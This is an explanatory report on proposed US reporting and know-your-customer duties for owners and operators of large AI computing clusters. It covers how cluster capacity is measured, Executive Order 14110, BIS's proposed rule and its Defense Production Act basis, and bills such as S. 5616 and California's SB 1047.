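# Reporting duties for owners and operators of large computing clusters

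## What is a large computing cluster, and how is its size measured?

A cluster reporting duty requires the owner or operator of a large AI computing cluster to tell a government that the cluster exists, where it is and how powerful it is. The duty applies regardless of which models, if any, are trained on the cluster. The best-known example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the implementing rule. Several US bills resemble it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, issued a rule on a related problem. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies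 headquartered in China and certain other places.

All of these texts depend on a measurement, because lawmakers who want reports on only the largest clusters must set a numerical threshold. The units come from chip data sheets and export regulations, and are easy to misread. For example, the same chip can have a peak speed of 989.5, 1,979 or 3,958 trillion operations per second, depending on how its maker counts.

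### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their criteria for AI chips included support for the number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, and memory that can deliver data very quickly. One example is the H100, from the US company NVIDIA, which by July 2024 accounted for more than half of the computing performance in that dataset. NVIDIA has since released faster chips, but the arithmetic works the same way for them.

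One H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold 40 billion numbers at two bytes each. Training a large model takes far more memory, so manufacturers put several chips into one server, four or eight for the H100's main version. In its white paper on the chip, NVIDIA gives the bandwidth between any two chips in an eight-chip server as 900 gigabytes per second.

Servers then need a network. During training, each chip works on its share of the data or of the model, and the chips must exchange results before starting the next step. If the exchange is slow, expensive processors sit idle. Cables and switches fast enough to prevent this turn a room full of servers into a cluster. NVIDIA's building block, which customers can use as a starting point, joins 32 eight-chip servers, for a total of 256 chips. The links between servers are usually slower than those inside them. One NVIDIA network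 card of the same generation carries up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

### Cluster, data center and campus

A computing cluster is a set of machines networked closely enough to work on one computation. A data center is the building that houses them, though people also use the term for a whole site. One building may hold several clusters with separate networks, or only part of a cluster that extends into a neighboring building. A campus is a site with several such buildings on adjoining land.

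The size of a cluster depends on which machines are counted together. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips in each of two neighboring buildings, with a fast network between them. Pilz and colleagues used the "contiguous campus" as the boundary, so they would record one system of 100,000 chips. Executive Order 14110 required the machines to be in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second. Someone who reads "data center" as one building would therefore find two clusters of 50,000 chips. The November 2026 export rule instead adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads.

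"Large" has no fixed meaning. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI. Pilz and colleagues put it at 200,000 chips, an estimated $7 billion in hardware and about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. They also found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. They therefore included any system with at least 1% of the performance of the leader at the time. This cutoff rises as leading systems improve, while a fixed number in a statute does not.

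### Speed and training compute

The speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it can perform each second (OP/s). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

One H100 running at 989.5 trillion OP/s would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. At that speed, one chip would take about 320 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would take less than 12 days. Training compute can't be calculated from the hardware alone, because the hardware determines only the speed and the user decides how long to run it.

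In practice no cluster runs at full speed throughout, so the estimate needs one more factor:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the machines achieve. *Training compute thresholds*, an external scientific study prepared in connection with the EU AI Act, uses the term "hardware-based" for estimates that use utilization. The alternative is to start from the number of parameters in the model, which are the values that training adjusts.

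FLOP stands for floating-point operation, an operation on numbers with a movable decimal point, as opposed to integers. NVIDIA uses "TFLOPS" to mean trillions of operations per second, which is a speed, while WilmerHale uses "10^25 FLOPs" to mean a total number of operations, so only the capitalization of the final "s" distinguishes a speed from a total. OP/s (operations per second) avoids this ambiguity and also covers integer operations.

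### Precision and sparsity

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which limits how finely they can distinguish one value from another. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, while eight allow 256. In one of the H100's two 8-bit formats, one bit holds the sign, four hold the exponent (roughly, the position of the decimal point) and three hold the digits.

That is crude, but precise enough for much of a neural network's arithmetic. NVIDIA (2022) explains in a technical article on the chip's design that the 8-bit format takes half the storage of 16-bit formats and doubles the throughput. The H100 can switch between the two formats from one layer of a model to the next. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025, and partly to 8-bit. A developer may therefore use the chip at its 16-bit speed, its 8-bit speed,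 or a mixture of the two.

The second complication is sparsity, which means that a matrix contains many zeros. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that can skip zeros in a suitable regular pattern finishes sooner. NVIDIA says this feature doubles the speed of its matrix circuits, and it prints the doubled figures in its specifications. On its H100 data sheet, NVIDIA marks most of the headline figures with an asterisk and explains in a footnote that they are halved "without sparsity". Engineers call the halved figure dense, meaning the chip's peak speed when it carries out every multiplication.

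| Number format, H100 (SXM version) | Advertised peak, with sparsity (trillion OP/s) | Peak without sparsity (trillion OP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The figure 1,979 appears twice, so someone who reports "1,979 teraflops per chip" could mean 16-bit with sparsity or 8-bit without. Measured on the same basis, the second corresponds to a chip twice as fast as the first. The version of the chip matters too, because the data sheet also covers an H100 on a plug-in card (the PCIe version), whose dense 16-bit peak is about a quarter lower, at 756.5 trillion OP/s.

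These conventions produce large gaps between speed figures for the same cluster. NVIDIA advertises its 256-chip building block as one exaflop, or 10^18 OP/s, which is the 8-bit figure with sparsity. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the same chips reach about 0.25 × 10^18 OP/s, a quarter of the advertised speed.

Researchers tend to use the more conservative convention. Pilz and colleagues add up the advertised non-sparse peak of every chip in a system at a stated precision. Their total for Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.0 × 10^20 OP/s, which matches 200,000 times the H100 figure above. Executive Order 14110 did not specify a precision for its cluster threshold. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted the omission the week the order was signed and guessed that the White House meant 16-bit, since AI companies usually report performance at that precision.

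### Why utilization falls below the peak

Peak speed is the speed a chip or cluster would reach if every circuit were busy at every moment. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip would have to perform about 295 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its 16-bit circuits busy. Some calculations reuse their data enough to do this, but others leave the circuits idle part of the time. Circuits also wait for results from other chips, and a cluster has further delays from its network and from machines that fail during a long run.

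NVIDIA's comparison of two versions of the chip shows that delivered speed need not be proportional to peak speed. The plug-in card has 76% of the main version's peak 16-bit speed but only 60% of its memory bandwidth. On a set of ten leading applications, NVIDIA put the card's delivered performance at 65% of the main version's. The 65% figure may not hold generally, because the applications included scientific computing and data analysis as well as AI, and the white paper predates the chip's final specifications.

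The training estimate multiplies peak performance by utilization. If the ten thousand chips in the example above ran at 40% of their peak (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would take 29 days instead of 12 to reach 10^25 operations. One argument for basing a legal test of capacity on peak performance is that an owner can look it up before switching anything on, whereas utilization varies with the job and the skill of the engineers. The drawback is that two clusters with equal peaks may differ greatly in how useful they are for training.

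### Total processing performance

US export rules deal with the precision problem by multiplying speed by bit length. The product is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the speed on a chip's data sheet. The rule uses values without sparsity. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

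For the H100, multiplying dense speed by bit length gives 15,832 at both 16 bits (989.5 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8), because halving the bits doubles the speed. An advantage of the measure is that it doesn't matter which of these two precisions the manufacturer advertises. On 64-bit numbers, however, the H100's matrix circuits perform only 67 trillion OP/s, for a product of 4,288, so the rule's instruction to take the highest value is necessary.

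The Bureau of Industry and Security still relied on this definition in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) refers to it in setting a ceiling of 21,000 TPP, and gives NVIDIA's H200 as an example of a chip below that ceiling.

CustomsMobile's copy of the export regulations, as of August 2026, instructs license applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of the individual chips. An eight-chip H100 server has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and the 256-chip building block has just over 4 million. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold in aggregate TPP. This total doesn't reflect how the chips are networked, so a thousand chips in a cluster have the same total as a thousand in separate offices, unless the rule also limits which chips to add together.

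### Who holds what

A duty also needs someone to perform it, and a cluster can have up to five different parties behind it:

- the building owner, who has the land and the structure and often provides power and cooling;
- the chip owner, who bought the hardware and may lease it out;
- the operator, the company that runs the machines;
- the tenant, the customer that rents computing power and decides what runs on it;
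- the model developer, who designs and trains a model, either as the tenant or through a tenant that sells the service on.

One company can be all five. At the other extreme, a developer in one country rents from a cloud company in a second, whose machines belong to a leasing firm and stand in a landlord's building in a third. Pilz and colleagues caution that a system's location does not show who uses it, because customers can reach many systems remotely. A tenant can also rent only part of a cluster, and an operator can divide even a single H100 into as many as seven separate instances. The H100 also has what NVIDIA calls confidential computing, which lets customers protect their data and applications while the chip processes them. An operator can therefore know exactly how many machines it runs but little about what a given tenant computes on them.

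Export lawyers have begun to draw similar distinctions. The compliance questions in Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) include who the contractual customer is, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether there is an intermediary between them.

### Cluster triggers and model triggers

A cluster trigger is a test based on hardware (capacity, networking, location or power). The reporting duty starts once someone has hardware that meets the test, even if no one has trained a model on it. A model trigger is a test based on a model, usually on the compute used to train it. The duty starts when a developer reaches the threshold, no matter whose machines it used.

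The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to models, not clusters, and WilmerHale notes that a provider has two weeks from meeting it to notify the European Commission's AI Office. Executive Order 14110 set thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^26 operations for a model.

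## What did Executive Order 14110 require of cluster owners?

Executive Order 14110 addressed cluster owners in one clause, Section 4.2(a)(ii) (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They would have to report any such acquisition, development or possession, including the existence and location of each cluster and its total available computing power.

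Because the clause covered possession, it applied to owners who had finished building before the order was issued, as well as anyone who bought or built a cluster afterward. The clause before it, 4.2(a)(i), covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A cluster owner had to report this information, in addition to the facts about its cluster, only if it was also developing such a model.

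The order left the definition of "large-scale" to the Secretary, who was to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the duty applied to clusters that met three conditions:

- the machines stood in a single data center;
- networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", meaning that a path of fast links joined any two machines even if no cable ran directly between them;
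- their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 OP/s, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips reach in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

Executive Order 14110 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting requirement within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. Because its instructions were to the Secretary, the order did not bind cluster owners directly.

### The survey of January 2024

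BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The news site MeriTalk later described the survey as a pilot. That same month, the White House announced that Commerce was already requiring companies to report on the most powerful models and on large clusters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the announcement referred to this survey.

In the Federal Register (2024), BIS did not name the survey's recipients, describing them only as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". BIS therefore chose them for their models rather than their clusters. A company that owned a very large cluster and only rented it out may not have received the survey, although the order's cluster clause covered it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the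 answers came from "major AI developers and compute providers". Both accounts can be true if those compute providers also develop models, as several of the largest cloud companies do.

BIS stated that the survey gathered information responsive to all of section 4.2(a), including the cluster clause. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), gives some hints about the questions. SIIA wanted BIS to revise its questions on benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators, all of which are about models. The survey may still have asked about clusters, because SIIA had no reason to raise questions its members didn't object to.

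### The proposed rule

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-time survey with a standing duty to report. The proposal would have added 15 CFR 702.7 to the regulations under which BIS surveys US industries. As Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) points out, BIS already had the authority to conduct such surveys, but mandatory periodic reporting was new. The order had called for reports "on an ongoing basis" only in its clause on model developers, and the proposal would have put cluster owners on the same schedule.

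BIS also rewrote the cluster trigger:

| | Interim trigger in the order | Trigger in the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A single data center | No condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical peak for AI training | 10^20 OP/s | Over 10^20 OP/s, without sparsity |
| Event | Acquiring, developing or possessing | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession, or planning to within six months |

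BIS gave no reason for dropping the single-data-center condition, a change that could bring in machines spread over several buildings or sites. The higher networking figure narrows the definition by excluding clusters with slower links. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a national registry of large chip clusters. It recommended using the order's definition for the registry, including the single-data-center condition and the 100 Gbit/s networking figure.

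BIS specified speed "without sparsity," which cleared up a point that had already caused confusion. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the figure with sparsity. An owner who used that number would have concluded that half as many chips were enough to reach the threshold. BIS also counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as is usual. It did not specify a bit length, so an owner could still have argued over whether to use a chip's 16-bit or 8-bit speed.

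The procedure had five steps.

1. Each quarter, anyone with a qualifying activity would email BIS a notification. The due dates were April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each notice had to include activities planned for the following six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, as many times as necessary.
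4. If BIS needed clarification, the company would have seven days to provide it, with the option of requesting an extension.
5. After a quarter with qualifying activity, the company would have to email a statement of "no applicable activities" for each of the next seven quarters in which it had none. After seven such statements in a row, it could stop until it had something new to report.

If the rule had taken effect, a company planning to buy a finished cluster on September 1, 2025 would have had to report the purchase in its April 15 notice, which covered plans through October 15. BIS would therefore have known about the cluster four and a half months before the sale. If the company then had no other activity to report, it would have sent its seventh and last "no activity" statement on July 15, 2027.

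By then, however, the cluster would probably still be running, and the proposal was unclear about whether its owner had to keep reporting. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the regulatory text covered only acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of one, which are all one-time events. Under a literal reading, an owner whose cluster had been running for years would have had nothing to report, and BIS would not have learned when the owner sold it or shut it down. But under BIS's own explanation of the rule, companies would have continued to file for as long as they met the reporting requirements, with a simple notice when nothing had changed.

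The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) suggested that a company should merely affirm that the cluster was still in operation. That would have taken little effort and kept the government's list current. Without some provision of this kind in a final rule, the list would not have stayed accurate for long.

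### Who counted as a "covered U.S. person"

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons". BIS defined these as US citizens and lawful permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS noted that its definition of a company could include universities and research centers.

This test depended on who owned the cluster, and the trigger set no condition on the country where it stood. A US corporation with a qualifying cluster in Norway would therefore have had to report it. A company organized under foreign law with a cluster in Virginia apparently would not, unless it held the cluster through a US subsidiary, because the words "located in the United States" applied only to individuals. A US parent might also have had no duty to report a Norwegian cluster that it held through a separate Norwegian company, because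 that company would not be a "foreign branch". BIS did not discuss either of the last two cases.

### What BIS would have asked

Under the proposal, BIS had to ask about four topics: the development of dual-use foundation models and the security of their training; the ownership and protection of model weights; the results of red-team tests; and other information on the safety and reliability of such models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The proposal did not mention a cluster's location or its total computing power, the two details the order had required.

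BIS could still have asked about a cluster, because the last topic ends broadly enough to include one and the list was expressly open-ended. BIS would also have learned from the initial notice that a cluster existed or was planned, but the proposal guaranteed no information beyond that. The proposal also suited cluster owners poorly, since a company that had a cluster but no model would have received questions mostly about models.

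MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on risks from advanced AI, proposed a fifth topic to fill the gap: "Information pertaining to the location, capabilities, usage, and security of applicable computing clusters." Its suggested questions went well beyond the order. They covered:

- the types and numbers of chips, and the links between them;
- planned expansions, power use and long-term electricity contracts;
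- sales or disposals of hardware in the previous six months, and who received it;
- the shares of capacity used for training, for running finished models and for work unrelated to AI;
- customers buying significant amounts of computing power, including some below the reporting threshold;
- the procedure for shutting the cluster down in an emergency.

MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to cut the electricity because the site had no universal cut-off.

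Owners could have easily answered some of these questions, such as those about chip inventory, which is an ordinary business record. Operators that rent machines to others would have found it much harder to report the division between training and other uses. MIRI acknowledged this when it wrote that providers would need to know what their customers were doing. A shorter fifth topic, limited to location, chip inventory and power, would have met the terms of the order without raising that problem.

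### Burden and thresholds

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The 333 hours is the lowest figure that BIS's range allows, although the Chamber of Commerce called it the maximum. With five companies, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

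The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all considered the estimate too low. The Chamber wanted annual reports, CCIA and SIIA wanted annual or semi-annual ones, and CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. None of them offered its own estimate, so it is hard to judge how far off BIS was. The Chamber said a report would take time from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, the teams that build and test models, the lawyers, and the business teams that forecast how much computing power customers will need. A cloud company would need those forecasts to say what it planned to build in the next six months.

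MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right and that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, such as within a week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. The case for frequent reporting is much stronger for models than for clusters, because a developer can decide on a training run within a quarter, whereas a cluster of this size takes planning and stays where it is once built. For clusters, an annual inventory and prompt notice of major changes would probably give the government nearly as much information as four reports a year.

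Most comments on thresholds were also about models. CCIA and SIIA asked for a consistent way to count training compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. MIRI agreed that training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but considered it the best available. It cited research that found the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

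If that rate held, the cluster threshold would also become outdated. After two years, the same performance would take an eighth of the compute, so a cluster with an eighth of the threshold capacity could train an equally capable model in the same time, at equal utilization, and its owner would not have to report it. The order allowed for this by telling the Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly. But BIS mentioned updates mainly because they might limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which suggests that it expected to raise the thresholds.

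### The legal basis, confidentiality and penalties

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 of the Act, now 50 U.S.C. 4555, allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly includes collecting information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 had earlier delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

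Section 705 also prohibits publishing or disclosing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense, and BIS treats them as business confidential. This protection covers commercially sensitive facts such as a cluster owner's planned capacity, but it does not stop the government from using them.

According to Mayer Brown, failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison under the existing survey regulations. The fine would be trivial for the owner of a cluster like Colossus, which has an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Any deterrent would have come from the possible prison term and the company's need to stay on good terms with its regulator.

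Industry was less worried about the confidentiality rule than about how BIS would carry it out. The proposal had companies send their notifications by email. SIIA objected to emailing an encrypted attachment and then emailing the password separately, because an intruder with access to the inbox would have both. It recommended a secure portal, perhaps modeled on one run by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and storage in an isolated environment. CCIA wanted BIS to publish its security protocols and to collect no more than it needed. All three business groups asked BIS to clarify that the reports would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many federal records.

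MIRI shared the concern about leaks and pointed out that a breach at BIS would be a serious security liability for data centers. It proposed sorting the information into three tiers, with the strictest protection for details of training methods and cybersecurity measures. But it argued that sensitivity should not excuse insufficient reporting. These positions are compatible, because BIS had proposed email in a draft and could have replaced it without changing what companies had to report.

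### Did the Act support a standing duty?

The more serious challenge was that the Act did not authorize the reports at all. At a U.S. House subcommittee hearing on the order in March 2024, a member from South Carolina called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" and asked what the reports had to do with defense production. The member argued that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Attorneys general of 20 states had made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee was divided on the question.

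Nothing in the passages of section 705 that BIS relied on limits the power to wartime. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, space and energy production, and BIS regularly surveys industries in peacetime at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. Critics who raised the point about war may have had the Act's better-known powers in mind. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, distinguishes Title I, which contains the statute's core powers of compulsion, from Title VII, which contains the information-gathering authority that Biden used. Requiring a company to disclose what it owns intrudes less than directing what it produces.

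BIS tied the reporting to defense production by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products more capable. BIS concluded that the government must be ready to act if the defense industry can't obtain suitable models. To decide whether to act, the government needs to know how many US companies are developing such models, plan to, or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so. BIS also gave reasons for collecting information on reliability, dangerous capabilities and protection against cyberattacks.

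Of the order's reporting requirements, the cluster duty fits this argument best. Industrial surveys traditionally cover who can produce something important for defense and how much they can produce, and a count of large clusters resembles a count of shipyards or chip factories. The demand for red-team results is further from that tradition, and BIS needed a longer chain of reasoning to connect it to defense supply. But BIS weakened its own case by proposing four topics that guaranteed no information on the location or capacity of clusters, which should have been its first questions if industrial capacity was the justification.

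The remaining objection is that the duty would have been permanent. Industrial surveys normally support a particular assessment, but the proposed rule would have required reports every quarter, with no end date, from any company that kept qualifying. BIS said the speed of change made this "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry necessary. The statute supports BIS's position to some extent, because it allows the president to require reports by regulation and lists industry studies as something the power "includes", which suggests that other uses are possible. But the reports must still be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. That would have become harder to show the longer BIS collected reports without making any decision under the Act, such as funding new capacity.

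On balance, BIS had the better argument about clusters, at least for a periodic count with a stated purpose. Its case for an indefinite quarterly duty was weaker, though still plausible. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI, but thought a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group, objected that the administration was sidestepping Congress. That objection has merit even if the reports were lawful, because a later president can revoke a duty created by executive order.

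### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The comment period had closed a little over three months earlier, but BIS had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly duty never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not finalized in mid-November 2024. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal, but a proposed rule is not binding. The only mandatory reports companies are known to have filed under section 4.2(a) are their answers to the January 2024 survey.

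It is unclear whether BIS kept, used or destroyed those answers. Revoking the order did not make them public, because the confidentiality rule that protects them is part of the Defense Production Act.

The revocation also did not remove the survey power, which comes from the Act and Executive Order 13603. BIS could send cluster owners a new survey without reviving Biden's order, as long as the Act is in force. Congress has extended the Act many times, most recently through September 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would change how parts of the Act work.

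## Which US bills would place duties on cluster owners and operators?

After President Trump revoked the order, a lasting federal duty to report clusters would have needed an act of Congress. Members of Congress and California legislators had already drafted provisions on large clusters, but none has become law. The drafts would require owners to register their hardware, sellers to report large purchases, or operators to establish who their customers are. The two most detailed are a Senate bill of December 2024 and a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

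### The senators' framework of April 2024

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group to propose federal oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The oversight would guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Office of Sen. Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024).

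The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a proposal by US senators, would require companies that sell or rent out a large amount of computing hardware for AI development to report "large acquisitions or usage" to a federal oversight body. These companies would also have to know and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The hardware duties take up one sentence in AGORA's copy of the proposal. The senators suggested the level in Executive Order 14110 as a possible threshold. They left open whether the oversight body should be an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency, and they proposed no penalty.

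The order had required the owner of a cluster to report it. Under the framework, whoever sold or rented out the machines would have reported instead. One practical advantage is that a few companies sell most AI chips and already have sales records. But a seller doesn't know whether the buyer later networked the chips into one cluster or moved some of them. A buyer could also split an order among several sellers. And a company that designs its own chips and uses them in its own buildings might have no seller to report it.

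### The Senate bill of December 2024

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary.

The bill's cluster duties apply to a "covered data center", defined as "a set of physically co-located machines" with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 OP/s, "including those connected by data center networking" of over 100 Gbit/s for training frontier models. The order made fast networking a condition. In the bill, the word "including" makes it read more like an example, so machines at one site might count even if only slow links joined them. The sponsors reused the order's numbers and may have meant to reuse its test as well, but an owner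 with a large, loosely connected site would have had reason to ask whether it was covered. The bill also doesn't specify a bit length or whether to count sparsity.

Any person who owned a covered data center would have had to report the facility's location and its owner's name to the under secretary. The order had also required total computing power. Without that figure, the government would have known that a cluster exceeded the threshold, but not by how much. An owner that doubled its cluster would have had nothing new to report. But the report would have taken very little work, so business groups' complaints about BIS's proposed rule would hardly apply to it.

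S. 5616 also covered different owners from BIS's proposal. BIS had limited the duty to "covered U.S. persons", which apparently left out a foreign company with a cluster in Virginia. The bill applied to "any person", regardless of nationality, so that company would have had to report. It is less clear whether the bill covered a US company's cluster in Norway, as BIS's proposal would have. The bill does not mention facilities abroad, and US courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise.

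The sponsors left the timing to regulations. Commerce would have had 180 days after enactment to set up the office, and the under secretary would have had a year to establish reporting procedures. The bill did not require reports of planned clusters, sales or closures.

The under secretary could have fined anyone who broke any provision of the bill up to $1 million per day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the survey regulations. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, about 5% of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. The bill's prison term of up to 10 years would have applied only to people who knowingly deployed a model after the under secretary had prohibited it.

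A second set of duties applied to sellers of advanced chips and to cloud providers. They would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons, which meant collecting at least:

- the customer's name and, if applicable, its internet address;
- the place where the customer would use the product;
- information on beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

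The standards would also have covered how to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. This was narrower than the framework, under which sellers would have reported every large acquisition.

These checks had no size threshold. The bill's definition of a cloud provider included anyone selling processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice, so a small web-hosting company with one foreign customer would have had to comply. But a US customer could have rented an entire 10^20 OP/s cluster without a check. A foreign company might have avoided the check by renting through a US subsidiary, because the bill treated any entity organized under US law as a US person.

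The sponsors introduced S. 5616 fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, and it expired with that Congress. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action on the bill after its introduction (*Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, 2024).

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, in late August 2024. Most of it concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster". Its definition closely followed the order's, covering machines "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 OP/s, that could be used to train AI. It left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. BIS dropped the same condition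 in its proposed rule about two weeks later.

Operating such a cluster did not trigger any duty until a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, with lower thresholds for further training of an existing covered model. For these customers, the operator would have needed written policies and procedures to:

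- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose, and means and source of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use, if the customer came back repeatedly;
- keep the internet addresses that the customer used for access or administration, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
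- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

An analysis for a California Assembly committee in June 2024 called these "know your customer" requirements. Unlike those in S. 5616, they applied to both domestic and foreign customers, and only to very large ones. S. 5616 also has no equivalent to the shutdown capability.

SB 1047 would not have required anyone to register a cluster. The Attorney General would have had to know who an operator was and request its records to receive them. The operator section would have required nothing of a company that used its whole cluster itself, because the company would have had no customers to identify. Such a company would still have had a developer's duties if it trained a covered model.

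Operators would also have had trouble deciding which customers counted. At 40% utilization, a cluster with exactly the threshold capacity performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. A customer with a tenth of that cluster would need about 290 days. The bill set no period for measuring use, so it is unclear whether a small share of a cluster, leased for a long time, was "sufficient to train a covered model".

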